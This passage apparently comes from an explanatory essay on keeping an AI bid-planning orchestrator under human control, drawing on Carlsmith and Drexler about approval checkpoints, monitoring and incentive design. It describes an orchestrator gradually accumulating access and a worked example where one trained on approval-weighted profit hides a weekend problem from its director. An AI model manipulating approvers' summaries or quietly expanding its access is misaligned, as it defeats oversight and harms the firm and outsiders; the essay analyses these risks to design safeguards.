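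Human checkpoints have a different weakness, in that the person may not meaningfully constrain the system. Carlsmith notes that it may then make no difference whether a person or an AI does that part of the process. A bid manager who approves 300 actions at two minutes each would need ten hours and will probably stop reading. If only the six actions that contact the client or commit the firm's money needed approval, the manager could spend twenty minutes on each and finish in two hours. That review would have covered the answer about weekends, which went to the client, but it wouldn't catch a slow build-up of access in which each request looked reasonable.

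Drexler separates participation, where people act inside the process and may slow it down, from guidance and monitoring, where they set its aims and watch it from outside. He argues from this that people can oversee basic AI research without delaying it, and he says that applications in the outside world raise different concerns. For the bid, monitoring would help with the orchestrator's build-up of access, because somebody could review its permissions once a month. But monitoring can't replace approval before an irreversible step, because a monitor who finds a wrong price after the bid is submitted is too late to correct it.

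The person at the checkpoint also relies on what the orchestrator tells them. Suppose a bid would be worth £40,000 to the firm on average. The director would approve it half the time after an honest summary, but 90% of the time if the summary hid the weekend problem. If the vendor trains the orchestrator to maximise the expected profit from its advice, the honest summary scores 0.5 × £40,000 = £20,000 and the one that hides the problem scores 0.9 × £40,000 = £36,000. Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen *if* the client accepted it. Both summaries would then score £40,000, and the orchestrator would gain nothing by manipulating the director. But he warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing instead of good.

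A firm can therefore keep a planner made of services under fairly good control if it limits the orchestrator's access, requires approval before irreversible steps and gives the approvers honest information. Most of these measures also protect the firm from losing money, so it has some reason to pay for them, but it has much less reason to pay for protecting other people. If a thousand builders use the same orchestrator, the harm it could do with access to all their mailboxes would fall largely on outsiders, while each builder can save two hours a bid by removing the approvals.
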